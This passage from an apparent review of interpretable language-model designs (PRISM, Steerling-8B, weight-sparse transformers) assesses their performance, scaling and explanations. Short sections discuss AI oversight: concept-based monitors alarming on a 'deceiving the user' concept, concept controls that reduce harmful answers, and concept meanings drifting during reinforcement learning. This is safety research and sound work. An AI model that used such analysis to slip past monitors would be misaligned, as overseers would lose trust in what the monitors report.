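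The largest model Yordanov and colleagues trained is small, with 12 layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and 250 million tokens of training text. Its perplexity was 29.5. A standard transformer of the same size reached 25.8. Among designs that also avoid the full cost of attention, Mamba reached 26.5 and DeltaNet 31.5. (These figures are not comparable with PRISM's, because the vocabularies differ.)

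Thirty-two averages can hold only limited information about a long text. When Yordanov and colleagues doubled the context of a smaller version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard transformer's fell slightly. Wider hidden states helped. This weakness matters because the design runs faster than the standard transformer only from about 32,000 tokens upwards, and nobody has shown that it predicts well at that length.

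### Do the channels mean what they seem to?

Yordanov and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate how clearly each prototype represented a single theme, based on the passages that activated it most. Prototypes averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the best set of sparse-autoencoder features from the standard transformer and 5.0 for its attention heads. The lead over the autoencoder features is small compared with the spread of about 2 points within each group. GPT-5.1 also identified nearly four unrelated themes per prototype on average, so a one-word label usually omits some of them.

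They then blocked single channels and measured how the next-word probabilities changed. In one sentence about inequality, blocking a "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" by a relative 16.6 per cent, from 3.2 per cent to about 2.7, and blocking a "male" prototype raised it by a relative 17 per cent, to about 3.8. In the four other sentences tested for "women", blocking the female prototype changed the probability by between −2.3 and +3.5 per cent. Blocking a prototype for New Zealand had a stronger effect, lowering the probability of "Zealand" by 21.5 per cent in a sentence about the explorer Abel Tasman.

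Perplexity on the rest of the text hardly changed in most of these tests, and Yordanov and colleagues describe the edits as highly surgical. But an edit that barely affects its target would also barely affect the rest of the text, so small side effects are weak evidence of precision unless the intended effect is large.

The COVID results are more troubling for anyone who wants to edit a model this way. Yordanov and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starts and found a prototype that responded to the pandemic each time, in layers 1, 7 and 6 respectively. In the third model, blocking this prototype lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22 per cent in a sentence about rehabilitation and raised it by 27 per cent in a sentence about hospitals short of ventilators. The label correctly described what activated the prototype, but a user could not have predicted from it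 whether blocking the prototype would raise or lower the probability.

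## Can a language model predict from named concepts?

A prototype in a language model has no name until someone looks at the passages that activate it. In a concept bottleneck, the designers choose named concepts first and then train the model to use them. This is harder for a language model than for a bird classifier, because 112 attributes may be enough to tell 200 species apart but not to predict the words in text on a wide range of subjects.

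Madsen and colleagues describe some of the ways earlier designs avoided the problem. Backpack language models (2023) give each word several learned vectors for its different senses and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them, but none of the senses is named in advance. Concept-bottleneck large language models (2025) use named concepts, which ChatGPT helped to write, but only for narrow tasks such as sorting reviews or news stories. The same project also built a chat model with concepts for harmful content. Concept bottleneck generative models (2024) add unnamed concepts to the named ones, because no fixed list covers everything a model has to generate.

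Guide Labs used this last idea in Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data.

### Building a library of concepts

Madsen and colleagues built their own list of concepts for general text, called Atlas, because none existed on the scale they needed. They built it mostly with other language models. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model gave each chunk about 10 to 15 tags. For example, a passage about rare creatures in a Pokémon game received the tags "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide".

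This produced 14 million different tags, which an algorithm grouped into 80,000 clusters. The language model scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. The model then named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates. Madsen and colleagues added about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, which brought the total to 33,732.

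A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training collection. A language model then checked the labels on 597,000 chunks that the smaller model had not trained on, rating how strongly each assigned concept was present from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The average rating was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken directly from the original tags. Many of the labels that Steerling learned from are therefore only loosely related to the text.

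### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each concept *c*, they listed the words *w* with the highest *lift*:

lift = (frequency of *w* in chunks labelled *c*) ÷ (frequency of *w* in all chunks)

If "tenant" is one word in 200 in the labelled chunks but one in 20,000 overall, its lift is 100.

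Nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts and wrote a name for each. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent and an incoherent one in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
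|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept on a nearby topic | 2.08 |
| A deliberately vague name | 1.62 |

The Atlas names had an advantage over the human ones because the language model saw 50 to 100 tags from each cluster it named, while the people saw only the word list. The result is still good evidence that most of the names suit the text they label. The study did not involve Steerling's internal variables, so it provides no evidence about them.

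### From concepts to a logit

Steerling is a *masked diffusion model*, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it simplifies testing which input words matter. Hiding a word from an ordinary language model gives it a kind of input it wasn't trained on, but Steerling's training included hidden words throughout. However, the importance scores they display for input words come from a slightly different calculation, which adds up the effects of small steps along a straight line from the vector for "hidden" to the vector for the real word. Only the two ends of that line are inputs that occurred in training.

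The concepts come in after the backbone has produced a hidden state *h* for a position. For each named concept *i*, a small network computes a score *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the concept also has a learned vector *K*ᵢ. A second network does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, with scores *u*ⱼ and vectors *U*ⱼ. The residual ε is whatever remains:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The output layer is linear, so the logit for a token *y* with output weights *W* splits in the same way:

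logit of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Suppose the model has to complete "my landlord kept my security …" and three concepts are active. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Score | Effect on "deposit" at a score of 1 | Effect on "guard" at a score of 1 | Added to "deposit" | Added to "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law (named) | 0.9 | 4 | −1 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Personal safety (named) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
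| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | | | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The model predicts "deposit", mainly because of the concept "tenant-landlord law". If a user sets that concept's score to zero and keeps everything else fixed, the logits become 2.0 for "deposit" and 2.4 for "guard", so the prediction changes to "guard". The real model can have 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts active for each token, so a full explanation may contain 160 terms plus the residual.

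### Why the residual stayed

As in PRISM, the parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the concepts do not restrict what the finished model can write. Only training encourages the model to use them, partly by randomly setting some of the residual to zero so that the model cannot depend on it.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. In its comparisons at three model sizes, models with and without the concept layer had almost the same average benchmark scores as each other throughout training.

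Madsen and colleagues got a different result when they removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the newer design. Without it, the model's loss was much higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the model scored about 31 per cent, against 36 per cent with the residual and 25 per cent for guessing. They decided that performance suffered too much without the residual and kept it.

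The two results may differ because the newer design compresses the vectors of the unnamed concepts to save memory. Their sum can vary in only 256 dimensions, while the hidden state in this test had 2,304. Without a residual, the model would lose much of the hidden state. In the notes to the released code, Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term", which understates its importance in this design.

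### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens.
- The concept loss measures how well the named scores match the Atlas labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

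An Atlas label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk but doesn't identify the token, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the concept's scores at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.6, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The loss also counts every unlabelled concept as absent, although absence was never checked. The independence loss detects only linear correlation, so the unnamed part can still repeat information from the named part in a nonlinear form.

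The model can lower its language-modelling loss by putting extra information into the named scores, which is the leakage found in image classifiers. Madsen and colleagues try to limit this with *teacher forcing*, which replaces the model's own named scores with the Atlas labels when it makes a prediction. The network cannot add information to those labels. Training used the labels every time at first, then gradually reduced their use to half the time.

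In small-scale tests, teacher forcing made the concepts match their names better. A language model looked at the words that each concept made more likely and rated how well they fitted its name, from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 3.7 when training kept using teacher forcing half the time and 2.6 when training phased it out. One likely reason is that Atlas labels describe the whole chunk, including the hidden words, so they help the model guess those words and teach it to connect each concept with its vocabulary.

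The model has no concept labels when it is in use, so it must eventually rely on its own scores. Madsen and colleagues pretrained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 150 billion in a stage called *mid-training*, when they phased out teacher forcing (giving the model the correct labels in place of its own scores). After that, only the concept loss discouraged leakage, as in a jointly trained image bottleneck.

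### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues claim that the cost of adding concepts does not grow as models get larger. To test this, they trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and a version of each with concepts. They trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes for each budget, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each one:

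lowest loss = a × (compute)^α

The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude.

The table gives the exponent α and, from a second fit, the loss each family would approach with unlimited compute and data. Brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Lowest possible loss |
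|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.87 with the standard models' exponent of −0.060, and by 0.85 with the concept models' exponent of −0.070. If these exponents are taken at face value, the concept models improve faster and would eventually overtake the standard ones.

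The smallest concept models probably cause this result. Every model uses the same concept library, so the concept layer makes up 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues think these models are too small to make good use of it, so their loss is unusually high. The problem shrinks as the backbone grows, and at 8 billion parameters the concept layer is only about 4 per cent of the model. A curve fitted to all the sizes is therefore too steep.

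The concepts also made the best model size grow faster with the budget. The growth exponent rose from 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) to 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) for next-token models, and from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686 for diffusion models.

Madsen and colleagues describe these changes as a small, fixed offset in the exponents. But a fixed percentage increase in loss would leave α unchanged, and α changed by more than its uncertainty in both pairs. The experiment shows no sign that the increase in loss grows with scale, but the distortion from the small models could hide such growth.

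### Predicting the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model

The second fit treats the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D* separately:

loss = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b

where L∞ is the lowest possible loss in the table, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Madsen and colleagues fitted it to the small diffusion models with concepts and used it to predict the loss of Steerling, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The prediction was 2.61 and the result was 2.72, so the model was about 12 per cent more uncertain about each token than expected. The simpler curve predicted 2.25.

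This forecast is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, especially since Steerling was also trained on a different mixture of text. However, it predicts the total loss of a model with concepts, not how much of that loss the concepts cause. Estimating their contribution would require the loss of a standard diffusion model with the same compute. The fit for standard diffusion models cannot predict that loss reliably, because their lowest possible loss could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.84.

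### How capable is Steerling?

The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier. The first column gives the average score on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The second gives the average score on six benchmarks after instruction tuning.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
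| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. Before instruction tuning, Steerling scored about 11 per cent below their average, a respectable result for the compute it used. After instruction tuning, it scored 26 per cent below. Most of the other scores come from the models' own reports, so differences in testing may explain some of the gaps.

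Madsen and colleagues did not train an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model without concepts on the same text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of using less compute or different data. LLaDA, also a masked diffusion model, is the closest in design, but it too used more compute.

Part of the pretrained model's shortfall came from a mistake unrelated to interpretability. The share of text hidden during training rose from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, which left the model with little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training used a more even range and raised the score from 29.8 to 46.4. The score on school mathematics problems rose from 14.0 to 44.4 with more mathematics in the training text.

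### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues use four measures of interpretability. The most prominent is *concept contribution*, calculated from the three parts of the correct token's logit:

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the security deposit example, the named concepts add 3.5 in total, the unnamed concept adds 1.5 and the residual adds 0.6. The concept contribution is (3.5 + 1.5) ÷ 5.6 = 0.89. It would also be 0.89 if the named concepts added nothing and the unnamed concept added 5.0.

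Steerling's concept contribution was 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues do not report how much of this came from named concepts, which could therefore account for most of a typical prediction or very little of it. Their definition of semantic faithfulness requires each variable to have a description that people can check, which unnamed concepts lack.

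People can try to name these concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* calls them "discovered" concepts and presents a sample of 50. But naming a variable after training is the same task as naming a sparse autoencoder feature, and needs the same evidence that the name is right.

### Does the model detect the named concepts?

The second measure is the concept loss on new text, which was 0.002. A model can get a low loss just by giving every concept a tiny probability, because most concepts are absent from any given chunk.

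A rough calculation, which does not come from Madsen and colleagues, shows how low. The Atlas labeller assigned about 8 concepts to each chunk in the test described above. If a model ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same probability, *p* = 8 ÷ 33,732 = 0.00024, its average loss would be

−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0022

A guess made without the text would reduce this further if it gave common concepts a higher probability than rare ones. The published figure of 0.002 has only one significant digit, so Steerling may do somewhat better than such a guess, but the figure is not evidence that it does.

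Ismail and colleagues used a better measure, which tests whether a concept scores higher in chunks with its label than in chunks without it. A model cannot do well on this measure by giving every chunk the same score. They found that larger models detected concepts about as well as smaller ones.

### Do the names match what the concepts do?

The third measure is the 1-to-5 rating from the teacher-forcing tests, which scores how well the words a concept promotes fit its name. A 4 means most of the words fit, and a 3 means some fit but many do not. Steerling scored 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction tuning. This is the best evidence that the names mean something in the finished model. However, the rating covers only a concept's effect on the output, and a concept that promotes legal words could still switch on for reasons unrelated to law.

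The fourth measure is the correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Lower is better, because when the parts overlap, the unnamed part may still carry information about a concept that someone is trying to remove. The correlation fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training and rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a reply can differ greatly from the message before it.

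All four measures improved with compute in the small models, which Madsen and colleagues take as evidence that larger models become easier to understand. They also report that Steerling's correlation of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone. But a second forecast, which used model size and training data as separate inputs and fitted the small models better, gave 0.62, so the parts overlapped more than it predicted.

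### Steering the model with concepts

If a concept's vector is part of the computation, a user should be able to change the model's text by adding the vector, which is called *steering*. Madsen and colleagues add it to the hidden states at a chosen layer and every later one, so the remaining layers have to process the change.

They tested 72 concepts. A language model gave the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two average ratings is low if either is low.

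| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the pretrained model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it also made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. The output layer was designed to use these vectors, but the earlier layers were never trained with them added.

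Mid-training therefore included four short phases in which the model learned to raise a concept's score when that concept's vector was added, and to favour words with a high lift for the concept. Steering improved and benchmark scores barely changed, but the harmonic mean was still no better than the pretrained model's with a simple prompt.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. An average concept score below 1 means the text often expressed the concept weakly or not at all. In one example, the unsteered model continued "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games, and steering changed the continuation to other subjects.

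### Safety and training sources

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept controls reduced the rate of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests from 80 to 29 per cent. The effect was larger than that of fine-tuning another 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples.

The controls suppressed concepts that were active in a harmful answer and also imposed on the model the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that". Imposing that pattern can produce a refusal even if nobody knows which concept caused the harmful answer, so the overall figure does not show how well the concepts identify the cause. Somebody also has to decide when to impose the pattern, and Guide Labs gives no figure for how often the controls block harmless requests. It acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability and that the results depend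 on the quality of the concepts.

Guide Labs also presents retrieving similar training passages as a way to find the source of an output. A separate network translates Steerling's hidden states into another model's vectors, and a search finds the nearest of the 11 billion chunks, so Steerling's own computation does not produce the matches. In the published example, the search returns passages about Abraham Lincoln for the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president". These passages are on a related subject but cannot be where the model learned the fact. Madsen and colleagues state that the method measures similarity, not cause.

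### Does training on labels only make the model look interpretable?

One objection to Steerling is that training a model on concept labels may teach it to display plausible concepts without using them for its decisions. If researchers train a model on the same signal they later use to inspect it, the signal may stop being informative.

This objection fails at the output layer because a named concept's contribution is one of the terms that make up the logit. The concept is therefore part of the model's computation by design, which isn't guaranteed for a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a finished model.

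The objection is stronger for the names, because leakage is still possible. A score named "tenant-landlord law" could also carry information about the writer's nationality or likely income. None of the four measures tests for this. The most direct check would be to replace the model's scores with accurate labels and see how much its predictions change, as researchers have done for image bottlenecks.

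It also applies to the earlier layers, where most of the model's computation happens. The concept layer receives only the final hidden state, after the backbone has largely determined which words are likely, so it cannot show intermediate steps such as the one from Dallas to Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

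## Could these designs reach frontier scale?

Steerling-8B, the largest concept language model, took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. *Frontier models*, the most capable models from the leading laboratories, take far more. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) gives almost 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, a figure the New York Times took from estimates by the research institute Epoch AI.

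| Training run | Operations | Compared with Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model used to fit Steerling's trends | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 1/250 |
| Steerling-8B | 7.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | At most 1,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Almost 10²⁷ | About 13,000 |

The Claude figure comes from a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which backslashN (2026) discusses in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure includes training after the first stage, and many of the models used considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

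The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, so the true gap could be from about 400 to 400,000 times. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of 13,000 in about six years, although a company that already owns the chips could achieve that increase in a single training run.

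Prototype models are further from frontier scale. The largest PRISM run used about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, estimated with the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. GPT-6 Astra used 2 million times as many.

Madsen and colleagues have checked their trends only up to Steerling. Applying them to a model like GPT-6 Astra would require them to hold at 3 million times the scale of the largest model in the fit.

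### Why the concept layer shrinks

Each named concept has a vector as long as the hidden state, and the network that scores the concepts needs about as many weights as all these vectors combined. If the list of concepts is fixed, doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the size of the concept layer. The backbone grows faster, because doubling both the input and output lengths of a weight matrix quadruples its size, and designers usually add more layers as well.

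The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of Steerling's 8 billion parameters, or about 0.32 billion. If the hidden state were four times as large and the backbone had four times as many layers, the backbone would grow 64-fold (4³), to about 490 billion parameters. The concept layer would grow only fourfold, to 1.3 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Madsen and colleagues also expect its share to fall below 1 per cent at frontier scale. Its share of the computation would fall less in models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

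A larger model may need a longer list because it can make distinctions too fine for a list of 33,732 named concepts to express. The number of parameters would not prevent this, since the list in the example could grow 16-fold, to about 540,000 named concepts, before the layer again took up 4 per cent of the model.

Labels are a bigger problem because the Atlas labeller already assigns many concepts that are only loosely related to the text, and finer concepts are rarer and easier to confuse. Someone would also have to check whether people can tell half a million concepts apart.

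### Would the cost stay small?

Besides the shrinking layer, other evidence suggests that these designs will scale. Steerling's loss was fairly close to its forecast, and the small concept models scored better on interpretability with more compute. Better settings alone improved PRISM considerably, and designers have had about a year to tune these models, compared with decades for standard networks.

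The case against starts from what a fixed cost means for a very large model. In the fit for standard next-token models, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. A model with a loss 1 per cent higher then needs

1.01^(1/0.060) = 1.18

times as much compute to catch up, whatever its size. PRISM's loss was 1.7 per cent above the standard model's on one collection of text and 5.3 per cent above it on the other. On this curve, those gaps correspond to about 1.3 and 2.4 times the compute. The conversion is rough, because the curve comes from other models and other text. But an extra third on a run of 10²⁷ operations is more than 3 × 10²⁶, over three times what most Claude models of 2026 used in total.

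The extra compute needed would be greater still if loss levels off near a minimum, as the second fit by Madsen and colleagues assumes, because each further 1 per cent reduction in loss would then take much more compute. Steerling still lacks a matched baseline. Both PRISM and Steerling come from Guide Labs and its collaborators, so replication by an outside group would be very valuable.

On this evidence, a frontier laboratory could probably train a model with a concept or prototype layer without a disastrous loss of ability. It is much less clear whether the explanations would be worth the extra compute.

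### The opaque backbone

Both designs explain only the model's last step, after the backbone has done most of the processing, and this limitation gets worse as models grow. In the example above, the part of the model outside the concept layer rises from 96 to 99.7 per cent of the parameters. The concept layer's shrinking share makes it easier to add to a large model, but also means that it covers less of what needs explaining.

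One option is to put readable layers throughout the backbone. The parity bottleneck of Mack and colleagues does this for every feed-forward layer, but takes 8 to 14 times the compute. Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the concept layer for the output and use post-hoc decomposition on the inner layers. An auditor could then compare two partial explanations, but the explanation of the inner layers would be no more certain than it is for a standard model.

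### Decisions spread over thousands of tokens

Frontier models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, or work as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps. Steerling can have 160 concepts active for each token, so an explanation of a 10,000-token output could contain 1.6 million terms. The concept layer also does not explain attention in the backbone, which links later tokens to earlier ones. If an agent deletes a file because of a plan it made 5,000 tokens earlier, the concept layer can show why "delete" scored higher than other words at that moment, but not how the plan led to that choice.

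A designer could reply that nobody needs to read every term, because a program could add up each concept's contributions over a whole task or raise an alarm whenever a concept such as "deceiving the user" becomes active. But the alarm would need a very low false-alarm rate. Even one false alarm per 100,000 tokens would affect about 10 per cent of 10,000-token transcripts.

PRISM and Steerling were tested on short passages and benchmark questions, so the results give little evidence about whether these designs could reach frontier scale. Ley and colleagues trace single tokens to training data and leave tracing whole sequences and documents to future work.

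### Concepts that change during reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good results, to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. These rewards do not depend on what the model's concept scores mean. For example, if an agent is rewarded for negotiating lower rents, its score for "tenant-landlord law" might keep that name but gradually come to measure how likely a landlord is to give in, because that is more useful for choosing the next word.

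This is the same leakage found in jointly trained image bottlenecks, but with the concept loss removed. The obvious fix is to keep the concept loss during reinforcement learning and then test the concept scores against fresh labels. Freezing the concept vectors would not be enough, because the backbone could still change what activates them.

The closest evidence, from Steerling's instruction tuning, is mixed. The concepts' effects on the output matched their names as well after tuning as before, but the named and unnamed parts overlapped much more. Neither result shows what happens after the long reinforcement learning that frontier models go through.

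### Knowledge without a vocabulary

A frontier model may use patterns that no one has named. Steerling's unnamed concepts could represent such patterns, and researchers may name some of them later, as mathematicians and doctors name new ideas once they see enough examples.

Some patterns may never get a useful name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, this would limit every method of explanation, including post-hoc decomposition. A built-in concept layer would at least show how much of a decision depended on unnamed patterns, provided that it reported the named and unnamed parts separately. Steerling's main measure does not separate them.

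### Making the weights sparse

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI sought a transparent model without building in concepts or prototypes. They forced nearly all of the network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and has less opportunity to mix unrelated things.

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. It also limits each layer's activations so that about one in four is non-zero.

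To see whether the models became easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in standard models with the same loss. Freezing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that they were necessary for the task.

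One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

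A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a value, averages this over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit works like this:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
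| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation, because nobody had used those inputs to find the circuit. Long lists also fooled standard models of similar ability.

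The other results are more modest. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Some parts of the circuits also had a single meaning within the task but not across all the training text.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that people can understand a substantial share of a sparse model's non-zero weights individually, without first choosing a task. This share is far larger than in standard models. The tests used a sparse model of code, a matched sparse and standard pair trained on simple stories, and a small standard language model.

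### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as standard models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips multiply full matrices quickly but gain little speed when zeros are scattered through them. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but think such models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of standard ones. They write that training an interpretable frontier model this way will be infeasible.

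Across the designs, cost rises with how much of the model becomes readable:

| Design | Readable part | Compute for similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Last step | About 1.3 to 2.4 times (rough conversion) |
| Steerling | Last step | Unknown |
| Parity bottleneck | Input to every feed-forward layer | 8 to 14 times |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Many single weights, in every layer | 100 to 1,000 times |

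If the last ratio held for large models, training with 10²⁷ operations would produce a weight-sparse model about as capable as a standard one trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. That is still well above Steerling. But the ratio may not hold, because Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Up to that point, widening a network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

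### Adding a readable part to a finished model

A developer that has already paid for a frontier model would rather add to it than train a new one. Researchers have added prototypes and concept layers to trained networks. However, the prototypes matched real examples less closely than prototypes trained with the network from the start, and the concept layers usually reduced accuracy.

More ambitiously, Gao and colleagues tried training a weight-sparse model as a readable counterpart to a standard one. *Bridges* translate hidden states between the two models, in both directions, before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training rewards the sparse model for matching the standard model's computation at each of these points, so that a forward pass can switch from one model to the other partway through and still predict well.

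In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the standard model text that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to convert this into a change in the standard model. The standard model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

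Training the sparse counterpart to match all of a frontier model's behaviour would take too much compute. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training it only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The counterpart might then support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. However, it could miss a behaviour that appeared only in other kinds of text.

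### Letting a frontier model build the small one

Many high-stakes decisions do not need to be made by a frontier model. A lender could instead use one to suggest factors that predict repayment, write code to calculate them from bank records and look for errors in the data. An algorithm such as CORELS could then choose a short list of rules, and the lender's staff could check every rule before using it. The frontier model would not assess applicants, and its hidden reasoning could affect a decision only through rules that anyone can read.

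There is evidence for each step, but none of it comes from a test of the whole arrangement. Language models have supplied concepts for image concept-bottleneck models since GPT-3, and they built most of Steerling's concept library. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the names and descriptions of PRISM's prototypes. Three rules applied to criminal records predicted about as well as COMPAS.

The arrangement loses much of its value if the frontier model also fills in the factors for each person. Suppose it reads an applicant's letter and gives a score for "stable employment". The rule that uses the score is readable, but the score could depend on the applicant's grammar or nationality. The frontier model is then the opaque first half of a concept bottleneck, and its scores need the same tests for leakage. Factors that a program calculates from records avoid this problem, but they leave out any information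 found only in the letter.

Small models are also no help when the task itself is open-ended, such as writing software or advising a patient over a long conversation.

### What would persuade a frontier developer?

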